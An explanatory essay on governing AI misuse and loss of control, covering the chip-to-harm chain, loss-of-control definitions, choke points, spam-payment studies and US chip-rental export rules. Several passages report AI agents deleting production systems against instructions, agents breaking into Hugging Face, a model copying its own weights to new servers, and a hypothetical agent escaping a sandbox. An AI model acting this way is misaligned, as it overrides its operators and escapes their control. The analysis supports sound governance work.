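# Choke points and intervention points in governing AI misuse and loss of control

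## The chain from chips to harm

Discussions of dangerous AI deal mainly with two kinds of threat. In *misuse*, a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance to write malicious software or plan an attack. In *loss of control*, an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set, in ways they cannot readily stop or reverse. Both threats depend on the same equipment. Someone has to make the chips, house and power them, train a model on them and deploy it, and then something further has to happen in the world before anyone is harmed. At each step, a company, agency or person may be able to notice the threat, slow it or stop it.

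*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) shows that this sequence, usually called a chain, looks more like a network. The researchers started from 36 model providers, gathered more than 13,000 public documents and used a language model to extract the relationships each document described. The resulting network links about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 without those that rarely appear. Many hold several positions in it. For example, a cloud company may also train models and sell applications. The method misses private deals and relies on English-language sources, so the real network is presumably denser. The order of the steps still holds well enough to follow.

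### The links, in order

The first link is the chip. AI models need vast numbers of simple calculations, so developers run the models on specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Nvidia and AMD design such chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the circuits. *Compute* usually means the processing power these chips supply for training or running models. A chip designer knows who placed an order and how large it was. It knows much less about where a chip goes after a resale, and it can infer little from an order about what the buyer will run.

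Many users of AI chips rent them from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which keep thousands of chips in data centres. A cloud company can see who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and which outside addresses the machines exchange traffic with, but it does not usually inspect what the customer computes. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises an argument by Heim and colleagues that this position gives cloud companies four possible roles: securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules against them.

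A developer turns compute into a model. In pre-training, it feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, it refines the model with less compute and more human labour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can afford this. Those that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called *frontier developers*. A frontier developer knows more than anyone else about its model's training, test results and known failures. It also uses models internally, sometimes before release, and outsiders learn little about this *internal deployment*.

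A neural network consists of layers of connected nodes, and training adjusts the strength of each connection. These strengths, called the *model weights*, are stored as numbers in a file. Anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model without the company that made it knowing. Some developers keep their weights on their own guarded servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, making it an *open-weight model*. Anyone can then download it, remove its safeguards and run it on machines that nobody monitors. The developer cannot take back the downloaded copies and may never learn who is using them.

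A developer can also copy a model's abilities without having its file. In distillation, the developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

*Inference* means running a trained model to produce answers or actions. Most people use models through an online service, either a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model. The service adds other software, such as filters against harmful requests. It may also supply the tools that turn a model into an *agent*, a system that takes many steps toward a user's goal with little supervision. An agent may browse the web, run code and make payments. The service provider can observe misuse in progress more closely than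 anyone else in the chain, because it holds the account details, the requests and the replies.

Often, though, several firms stand between the developer and the person typing. In the dataset built by Cen and colleagues, for example, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reaches OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that no single party in such an arrangement has all the relevant knowledge. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it. The deployer, a firm that adapts the model to a purpose, is often smaller and less technically capable, yet it shapes the model for the settings where harm occurs. The user understands the use but may never hear of the weaknesses. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the European Union's AI Act, that a model provider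 cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once somebody has connected the model to particular tools in a particular setting.

The last step is from output to harm. Sometimes it is short, as with a fake intimate image, which does damage as soon as someone shares it. A weapon, however, requires materials, equipment, somewhere to work and people with practical skill. Fraud requires bank accounts, and a cyberattack requires a vulnerable target and a route to it. The people who control this step mostly work outside AI, at chemical suppliers, banks and network operators. They see an order, a transfer or a strange login, usually with no sign that a model played any part. How much this step holds attackers back is uncertain. For biological and chemical weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found it difficult to assess how far material barriers still constrain anyone.

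### What counts as loss of control

Misuse depends on a person's intent and is fairly easy to define. Loss of control is harder to define because the phrase can cover anything from a coding assistant ignoring an instruction to human extinction, and published definitions divide that range in different places.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models defines loss of control broadly, as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) observes that, under this definition, loss of control has arguably happened already. For example, one coding system wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing.

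Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, propose degrees of loss of control instead of a single definition. They rate events by severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be; their example is human extinction.

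*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) recounts an episode that looks like a deviation. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that had been assigned a routine bug fix chose to delete and rebuild the live environment as the most efficient solution, causing a 13-hour outage.

Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in costs. They took the figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and adjusted it for inflation. They stress that none of their boundaries is exact, and the evidence for them is thin. From 130 works they extracted 40 scenarios that at least one of four governance documents would count as loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. The least costly of these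 comes to about $30 billion, so none falls in the deviation band. The researchers also used the same cost estimate for both scales, so persistence is not measured separately, and an event that did enormous damage in an hour and then stopped would score as highly persistent. The three degrees are therefore more useful for describing loss of control than for measuring it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control more narrowly, counting only scenarios in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and people could get control back only at extreme cost, if at all. This excludes deviations, and the report treats unintended behaviour by present systems separately, as a matter of reliability. It probably also excludes cases of bounded loss of control where recovery is not extremely costly. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), required that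 there be "no clear path to regaining control", a phrase still used in the 2026 executive summary. That wording left unclear whether a scenario with a slow and extremely costly recovery would count, whereas the new definition includes it.

The two schemes nearly agree at the top of the range. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases a response plan on the newer definition and notes that control could be impossible to regain even without extinction, since humanity might survive but be marginalised indefinitely. The *Playbook* is inconsistent about whether that outcome would be "strict", because its executive summary limits the category to extinction and its main text gives extinction as an example.

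The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, as it defines the term. It drew on evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

None of these definitions requires an AI system that seeks power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it, because enough disruption would be sufficient to cause this. Gruetzemacher describes a similar case, in which many agents interact faster than people can supervise them and nobody can step in when something fails.

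### Two cases

Suppose a small group wants a chemical weapon but has no chemist, so it opens an account with a chatbot and asks for help. Other people have already bought the chips and trained the model, so the group never deals with a chip seller or data centre that might notice it. The company running the chatbot is the first that could notice the group.

The chatbot may refuse to help the group. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Users could still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the group gives up on the chatbot, it can download an open-weight model and run it on its own or rented hardware, without using the online service. Whichever model it uses, it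 still has to find chemicals and other materials, equipment and a place to work, and its suppliers will not have seen what it asked the model.

Suppose a developer gives an agent a programming task on machines with no open route to the internet, and the agent finds a flaw in the barrier and continues working outside it. Checks on chip buyers and new customers would not catch the agent, because it has bought no chips and opened no account. Screening requests to a public chatbot would not catch it either, and the model it runs on may not be on public sale. The developer's own staff are the first people who could notice.

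The agent needs somewhere to keep running. One way is to copy its weights to other machines, which requires moving a very large file and finding enough chips to run the copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, took what researchers had presented as its own weights and copied them to new servers. According to the same report, models could not reliably pass the identity checks that guard access to cloud computing.

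The other way is to leave the weights in place and act remotely, sending each step back to the original machines or to a commercial API. Bollinger and colleagues expect this route to matter more as models do more of their reasoning at the time of use. They argue that every reasoning step of an agent with frontier abilities has to pass through a few cloud providers.

An agent operating worldwide would need much more. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, power, production facilities and autonomous robots, though a subset of these might be enough to sustain it in one region.

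| Link | Group seeking a weapon | Agent that leaves its machines |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Skips the purchase; others bought them | Skips the purchase; the developer bought them |
| Data centres and cloud | Needs them only through the chatbot, or rents a little capacity for an open-weight model | Needs them to keep running |
| Frontier developer | Skips it; the model already exists | Starts inside it |
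| Model weights | Needs them only if it leaves the chatbot | Needs them only if it copies itself |
| Online service | Needs it, unless it downloads a model | Skips the public service; may use an API |
| Steps after the model | Needs materials, equipment and skill | Needs network routes and access to other people's machines |

### Intervention points and choke points

An *intervention point* is any place in the chain where someone can detect, slow or stop a threat. The chatbot's filter and the chemical supplier's order desk are both examples. A *choke point* is an intervention point that few actors control and that most routes to the harm must pass through.

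Cen and colleagues say that choke points arise when a small number of actors control the flow of some AI asset. This covers the first half of the definition and suits their interest in market power and in shocks that spread from one firm to many. For stopping a threat, the second half, that there is no way around the control, matters just as much. The chatbot company fully controls its own filter, but the group can try a competitor or download a model, so the filter is an intervention point and not a choke point.

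One place can also be a choke point for one threat and irrelevant to another. Bollinger and colleagues call inference at the large cloud providers a choke point, which it may be for an agent that depends on a frontier model. They add that outsiders see less as agents move from cloud machines to hybrid set-ups and then to fully local ones. Alexander, cited in *Beyond Training*, argues that highly capable open-weight models have made control through compute partly obsolete, because people can run them without going through a handful of cloud companies. Whether something is a choke point therefore depends on the threat and what other routes it has. Nearly every route to a frontier model starts with ASML's machines, but refusing to sell one today would not stop a group that already has a chatbot account.

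## How to tell whether a point is a choke point

By definition, a choke point has few controllers and lies on most routes to the harm. A point can fit that definition and still be of little use against a threat. Its controllers may be unable to see what passes through it, or may lack the power to turn anyone away. Turning people away achieves little if they can find a replacement by the next morning, and it may cost thousands of lawful users something they need. So there are six questions to ask of any candidate:

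1. Do few actors control the point?
2. Do most routes to the harm pass through it?
3. Can its controllers see and measure the activity there?
4. Can they refuse access?
5. How long would someone they refuse need to find a substitute?
6. How much would lawful users lose?

### Control over chips and over networks

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, lists four properties that make compute practical to govern. Large-scale training and deployment are detectable, because they often take thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Compute is excludable, because a seller can withhold a physical chip, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to keep from people. It is also quantifiable, so people can easily measure, report and verify it. Its supply chain is concentrated, with a few companies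 dominating several key steps in making the chips, and inelastic, so output responds slowly to demand.

Compute therefore does well on control, visibility and refusal, and a buyer who loses access cannot quickly find another manufacturer. But a particular harm may not require much compute. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes how, in 2021, two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalises toxic molecules, and changed it to reward toxicity instead. Within a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxins and predicted that some were more lethal than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built the program from public data and software and did not need advanced chips, so requiring a licence to export those chips would not have stopped them.

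*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why control over an economic network tends to concentrate in a few hubs and stay there. New members join the hubs where others already are, so the busiest hubs grow busier. SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment instructions, grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A rival would have to offer a better service and persuade many banks to switch together, so a bank that loses access to SWIFT has no comparable alternative.

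Farrell and Newman distinguish two powers that a hub can give a government. Under the *panopticon effect*, the government collects information that passes through the hub. Under the *chokepoint effect*, it limits or penalises other people's use of the hub. Each power requires legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions suited to using that power, so a government can have one without the other. They argue that in internet communications, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no institutions for demanding that other states be cut off. In financial messaging, it could do both, provided its allies agreed. So visibility and refusal need separate questions, and the "few actors" at a choke point are sometimes a few governments that must all agree.

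Farrell and Newman exempt commodity markets with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure from their argument, and they expect networks to resist change only in the short to medium term. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as an advantage over others "in a contained system", which presumably means one they cannot easily leave. Using a choke point also gives people a reason to leave the system. Farrell and Newman cite the historian Heidi Tworek on Germany, which in the early twentieth century responded to British control of submarine telegraph cables by trying to develop wireless.

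### The cost to lawful users

Anderljung and Hazell treat misuse as a sequence in which someone acquires the capability and misuses it, the harm reaches its victims, and other people respond. They generally prefer to intervene late, because more facts are available by then. For example, when someone asks a chatbot for the most effective ways to hack a network, the chatbot company often cannot tell whether the request comes from a criminal or from the network's own security staff, but the intent is clearer to someone who sees an actual break-in.

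They make an exception when late interventions do not work well enough, the potential harm is large, and a targeted restriction is available. Their example of the first condition is nuclear weapons, which are so difficult to defend against that states try to stop others from acquiring them.

To compare what a restriction prevents with what it costs, they multiply two ratios:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\text{misuses}}{\text{uses}}\times\frac{\text{average harm of a misuse}}{\text{average value of a use}}}_{\text{Value Ratio}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ of misuses caught}}{\%\text{ of uses caught by mistake}}\times\frac{\text{average effect on misuses}}{\text{average effect on uses}}}_{\text{Targetedness Ratio}}$$

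The product is the harm that the restriction prevents divided by the benefit that it destroys. Above 1, the restriction does more good than damage, before counting the expense of running it. (The paper's prose defines the Targetedness Ratio the other way up, but only the printed formula fits the argument.)

Suppose 100 of every million requests to a chatbot are malicious, and a filter blocks 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It will block 90 malicious requests and 9,999 lawful ones. If blocking a request prevents all of its harm or benefit, the filter is worth having only when the average malicious request does at least 111 times as much harm as the average lawful request does good. A request for serious help with a chemical weapon would easily do that much harm, but a request for an offensive joke probably would not.

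Most routes to a harm pass through a choke point, but a lot of lawful activity usually does too, so refusing access there tends to burden lawful users. One way to reduce that burden is to block nobody. Anderljung and Hazell favour measures such as logging a model's outputs or marking them as machine-made, which barely affect lawful users and help someone later in the sequence to act.

### How spammers got paid

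Computer scientists have searched in unusual detail for a choke point in the trade in goods advertised by spam. The spammers mostly worked on commission for online stores known as affiliate programmes. A sale required a chain of services: someone to send the email, a registrar to supply the site's domain name, a company to host the site, a bank to collect the card payment and a supplier to ship the goods. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) looked for the link with the fewest alternatives and the highest switching cost.

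From August to October 2010, the researchers collected 969 million web addresses from spam, using seven outside feeds and their own spam-sending programs. Automated browsers visited the domains behind 98% of those addresses. The researchers kept the sites that sold medicines, replica luxury goods or software, grouped similar pages together, and traced them to 45 affiliate programmes using 69,002 domains. They then attempted 120 purchases, each with its own prepaid Visa card. Of these, 76 were authorised and 56 settled, and the card issuer's records identified the seller's bank.

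| Link | Concentration | Replacing a lost supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Web hosting | The Romanian company Evolva hosted just over 10% of the web servers | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers, some for as little as $5 per thousand |
| Domain names | The Russian registrar NauNet had registered almost 40% of the domains | About 900 accredited registrars; names for under $1 each in bulk |
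| Card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the spam-advertised goods | Thousands of banks but few willing; days or weeks to open an account |

Concentration alone does not make a service a choke point if its customers can replace it quickly. NauNet registered a large share of spammers' domain names, but a spammer it dropped could register a new name elsewhere almost at once. A seller dropped by its bank had to satisfy a new bank, a payment processor and the card network. The researchers found no one, not even a middleman, who would provide a working account in less than five days.

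The 95% figure measures spam volume, not money. It also rests on the assumption that all the sites in a programme used the same bank, which the test purchases confirmed with two exceptions. The researchers kept making purchases for another four months. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but only one bank appeared that the researchers had not already seen.

Soon afterwards, Visa and the owners of copied brands began to cut the payments off. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011. A brand owner would buy something from a site and file a complaint, the card network would trace the bank, and the bank would have to act or face fines. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed the effects on 40 programmes selling medicines or counterfeit software. Over two years they tried to place 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and they obtained records of roughly 170 complaints.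 Nearly every account named in a complaint fell out of use within 30 days.

The table shows the next test purchase from a programme after one of its accounts stopped working. The result depended on what the programme sold.

| Account that went dead | Next purchase used a different bank | No further purchase succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Software, after a complaint | 8 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Software, no complaint | 18 of 44 | 8 of 44 |
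| Medicines, after a complaint | 25 of 32 | 4 of 32 |
| Medicines, no complaint | 66 of 141 | 26 of 141 |

Complaints seem to have closed software sellers but only moved pharmacies. The numbers are small, and some sellers had learned to turn away test buyers, so a failed purchase did not always mean a closed shop. Messages from the sellers support the finding, however. One wrote on a Russian-language forum that all the counterfeit-software programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the persistence of one software manufacturer, which pursued every programme and then each new account until even banks used to risky clients had no reason to take these ones. The campaign against pharmacies was less thorough, and the pharmacy business was larger and more profitable.

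Changing banks was still costly. Banks commonly held back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and a seller forced out could lose that money. But the sellers adapted, and the choke point lasted only a few years, and only for people who kept up the pressure. Some sellers demanded identity documents to keep out test buyers, though one spammer complained that only about a tenth of his orders now went through. Two programmes selling software stopped offering the complaining company's products and kept their banks. Pharmacies disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries. Close to 90% of their transactions carried the correct category code in 2010, but close to 70% carried a false one in the last two months of the study. By 2016 sellers also had a substitute. The summary of a conference talk from USENIX (2016), a computing association, describes "bullet-proof" card-processing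 services as essential to online sellers of counterfeits.

The three banks were a choke point only for spam that sold something directly. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing them would not end spam, because a significant portion of it made no direct sales.

The spam trade was vulnerable because it depended on profit, which many threats do not. In slides, Savage (2013), who worked on both studies, defines a bottleneck partly by its effect on profitability and puts profit in this business at about 16%. A seller with that margin may give up when costs rise, even if it could have found another bank. A group that wants a weapon has no profit margin to protect and may need to succeed only once. The method of *Click Trajectories*, which compares links by concentration and by the cost of replacing them, applies to AI better than its result does.

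### Barriers in a row and ways around them

A choke point is rarely the only obstacle, so it helps to know how several obstacles add up. Suppose that an attempt to cause harm has to get past three barriers in series. The first stops 50% of the attempts that reach it, the second 80% and the third 90%. The share that gets through is

$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.01,$$

or 1%. None of the barriers is perfect, but together they stop 99 attempts in 100.

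Now suppose that 20% of attempts take another route that meets only the first barrier, as might happen when people download an open-weight model instead of using a guarded service. The share that gets through becomes

$$0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.108,$$

or 10.8%. The second route carries a fifth of the attempts and about 93% of the successes. An attempt on it is 50 times as likely to succeed, so even a trickle matters: if only 2% of attempts went that way, the overall success rate would roughly double, from 1% to 2%.

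This changes which improvements are worth making.

| Change | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 10.8% |
| Third barrier stops 99% instead of 90% | 10.1% |
| Third barrier stops everything | 10.0% |
| First barrier stops 75% instead of 50% | 5.4% |
| Second route gains a barrier that stops 80% | 2.8% |

In this example, the choke point is the weakest barrier. Improving it halves the number of successful attempts because it is the only barrier that everyone meets, whereas perfecting the strongest barrier barely reduces that number.

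The 20% can also change. People who fail on the guarded route have a reason to look for the other one, and tightening the guarded route may send more of them there. If everyone switched, half of all attempts would succeed. But the second route may require more skill or give access to a weaker model, which would keep the share down and perhaps make each success less harmful. The arithmetic would not reflect that reduction in harm, because it only counts successes.

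Multiplying the three rates also assumes that each barrier works as well on the attempts that get past earlier barriers as it does on all attempts, which is often false. Suppose the barriers were tested separately against all attempts and stopped the same 50%, 80% and 90%. If each barrier always stops the least skilled attempts, the second stops everything the first would have, and the third stops everything the second would have. Together, the three then let through 10% of attempts, the same as the third alone.

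Barriers can also share a weakness. Suppose they work as described against nine attempts in ten, but the tenth uses a stolen staff password that opens all of them. The fraction that gets through is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or 10.9%. That is almost the same as with the second route, because the password is in effect an unguarded route. Three filters built on the same model could fail this way if a single rephrasing gets past the model. A chatbot's filter and a chemical supplier's order check are less likely to fail together, because they belong to different companies and rely on different evidence.

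An attacker who has a 1% chance of getting through on each try, and can try a hundred times unnoticed, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if the tries are independent. A barrier that also identifies the person it stops can end the attempts early, so it is more useful than one that only blocks the same share of tries.

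## Chips: who may buy them and who may rent them

Chip manufacture is the link in the chain closest to being a choke point, and the United States uses it mainly against China. The US government has for years decided which Chinese companies may buy the chips, and since November 2026 it has also claimed the power to decide which may rent them abroad.

### Why so few companies make them

A lithography machine prints circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML is the only company that sells machines that use it. ASML developed them over about two decades with specialised makers of lasers and mirrors, so a rival would need equally capable suppliers as well as a machine of its own. Chinese manufacturers cannot buy these machines, so they print fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times on older equipment, which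 is slower and spoils more chips.

A leading-edge chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and manufacturers learn to avoid defects mostly by making many chips, so the largest manufacturer tends to stay ahead. By most estimates, TSMC makes about 90% of leading-edge chips, and Samsung and Intel make most of the rest.

An AI chip also needs a fast supply of data, or its processor sits idle. Manufacturers therefore package the processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Chip design is less concentrated. Nvidia has most of the market, partly because so much AI software runs on its programming tools, but AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei also design AI chips. A customer can change designers more easily than a designer can change manufacturers, and most designers outside China depend on TSMC.

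China is at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. China's leading AI developers have continued to use Nvidia hardware for their flagship models, especially in the early, most intensive stage of training.

### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. An exporter first classifies the chip, then checks whether its destination, recipient or intended use requires a licence. If so, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the parties and the risk that the chips will end up in China or in military use. According to a legal advisory on Mondaq, civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value involved, whichever is greater, and a criminal conviction can bring up to 20 years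 in prison. US rules also cover many chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there rely on American technology.

Chips that need an export licence can still be sold if the licence is granted. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of certain chips to China. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to users in the United States, and require the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users.

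BIS guidance from May 2026 confirmed that a company with a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever it is located, needs a licence to buy the chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

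### How chips leak

In transshipment, an exporter sends chips to a permitted country and someone there sends them on to a restricted one. A front company hides the real buyer behind an owner who can pass the checks. Renting is simpler because the chips stay in a lawful data centre and the customer uses them over the internet.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The evidence that smuggling happens is firmer than the evidence of its scale. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that Nvidia's B300 chips were found in a data centre used by China Telecom, and Hindustan Times describes several large clusters in China built with smuggled hardware.

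The best-known suspected case is Megaspeed, a data-centre company headquartered in Singapore. It has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, enough for roughly 190,000 to 250,000 chips at $30,000 to $40,000 each. At one point it was also due to rent 68.4 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia. ChinaTalk uses the case to show how computing power reaches Chinese firms through harmless-looking intermediaries. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation, but that does not prove a crime. The $7.5 billion is the value of the chips Megaspeed bought, not of what Chinese companies received.

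Renting grew out of a gap in the rules. In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, without expressly mentioning rented computing power. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) recounts that Chinese companies then appeared free to rent chips they could not buy, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of chip importers. Citing a White House statement, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told Hindustan Times that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand.

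Fedasiuk also points out that Singapore accounted for nearly 20% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI developer is based there. This is weak evidence of leakage, because companies can be invoiced in Singapore for chips delivered elsewhere.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect three days later, while the agency was still collecting comments. The rule's stated aim is to keep certain foreign actors from using American computing power against US national security. (Its text uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, to mean AI, as an executive order requires.) Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or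 in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Iran or North Korea.

The limit is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, BIS's measure of chip power, which multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the values it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit works out at

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760\ \text{H100s}.$$

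Newer chips score higher, so it takes fewer of them to reach the limit. Separate sites count together if they share work as a single system. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low, at less than half of what a company could have exported without a licence under an earlier rule that the government never enforced.

A company is treated as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is in Singapore. The supplier must also find out what know-your-customer checks the data centre makes, including whether Chinese entities directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also covers non-Chinese customers that train or provide models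 for Chinese companies.

These obligations continue after delivery. A data centre that later begins renting more than the limit to Chinese companies needs a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. Data centres that were doing so before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

The examples below apply the rental control to some invented customers.

| Customer and use | Chips | Licence required? |
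|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, training a model | 5,000 H100s in Malaysia | Yes |
| Japanese company training a model for a Chinese one | 5,000 H100s in Japan | Yes, if the supplier has reason to know |
| Chinese company running a chatbot | 500 H100s in Malaysia | No, below the limit |
| Chinese online shop, only ranking products | 5,000 H100s in Malaysia | No, but BIS must receive a report |
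| Chinese company training a model | 5,000 H100s in Virginia | No, as ChinaTalk reads the rule |

The online shop benefits from an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", tools that only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. BIS says it exempts these tools because they do not pose the same security threat. A system that generates new content does not qualify.

Export controls do not cover the company in Virginia because they apply only when chips leave the country, or are transferred or put to a different use abroad. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this gap. The gap does not extend to foreign data centres run by American companies.

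A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. Buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments monthly. BIS chose these five countries for their higher risk of diversion. Fedasiuk finds the inclusion of the four Asian countries unsurprising, since they are hubs for chip rental and transshipment, and thinks Brazil may be included because it has looser rules on disclosing who runs a company.

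The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad under a self-certification scheme. TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to some Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk.

### What the rule might achieve

ChinaTalk estimates that about a fifth of China's AI computing power was rented abroad in November 2026. The rented share rises to a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, for computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. In April, the newsletter had estimated that more than a third of all Chinese computing power was rented. The estimate of a fifth comes from a new model, and its makers describe the results as illustrative.

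Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold roughly 94% of the capacity that the research group Epoch AI tracks at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants. An official looking for large clusters can therefore start from a short list, though it may leave out the best-hidden ones.

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how long it delays Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of frontier computing power. Each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month to that delay by the end of 2028. The share stopped depends on how much the rule covers, how many licences BIS approves and how much computing power leaks anyway.

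Suppose the rule covers 95% of the rented compute, BIS approves licences for a fifth of that, and 30% of the remainder leaks. The rule would then stop

$$0.95 \times 0.80 \times 0.70 = 0.53,$$

or 53%, for a delay of between five and six months. If a generous reading of the recommender exemption reduced coverage to 60%, the rule would stop 34% and the delay would be between three and four months. These inputs are invented, but the exemption could matter a lot. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes to be ByteDance, whose apps rely on recommending videos.

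The delay is in computing power. ChinaTalk expects the gap in what models can do to be narrower, because a developer that is behind can copy ideas, train on a stronger model's answers or use stolen weights. The developer would still need chips to run the resulting model for many users.

Reports from the companies suggest that actually closing off access would have a substantial effect. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it expects to take a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese developer, could be delayed until 2027. But that model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at stopping others from training on their models'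 answers, so the rule would explain at most part of the delay.

### Doubts about enforcement

BIS may not have the legal power it claims. It previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, because the customer receives no chip, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority to such services, the Remote Access Security Act, which WilmerHale notes has not become law. The agency now also argues that its 2023 rule already barred exporting chips to a data centre if a Chinese user remotely took more than half of its computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about earlier deals contestable, and a data centre that signed contracts under the older advice would have a reason to contest them.

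The politics are just as uncertain. BIS must enforce the rule, but its announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it (BIS 2026). According to ChinaTalk, a week after the rule's release President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal that included allegations of chip diversion. ChinaTalk concludes that enforcement is now in doubt. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a middle path between strict enforcement and deal-making with China as the most likely outcome.

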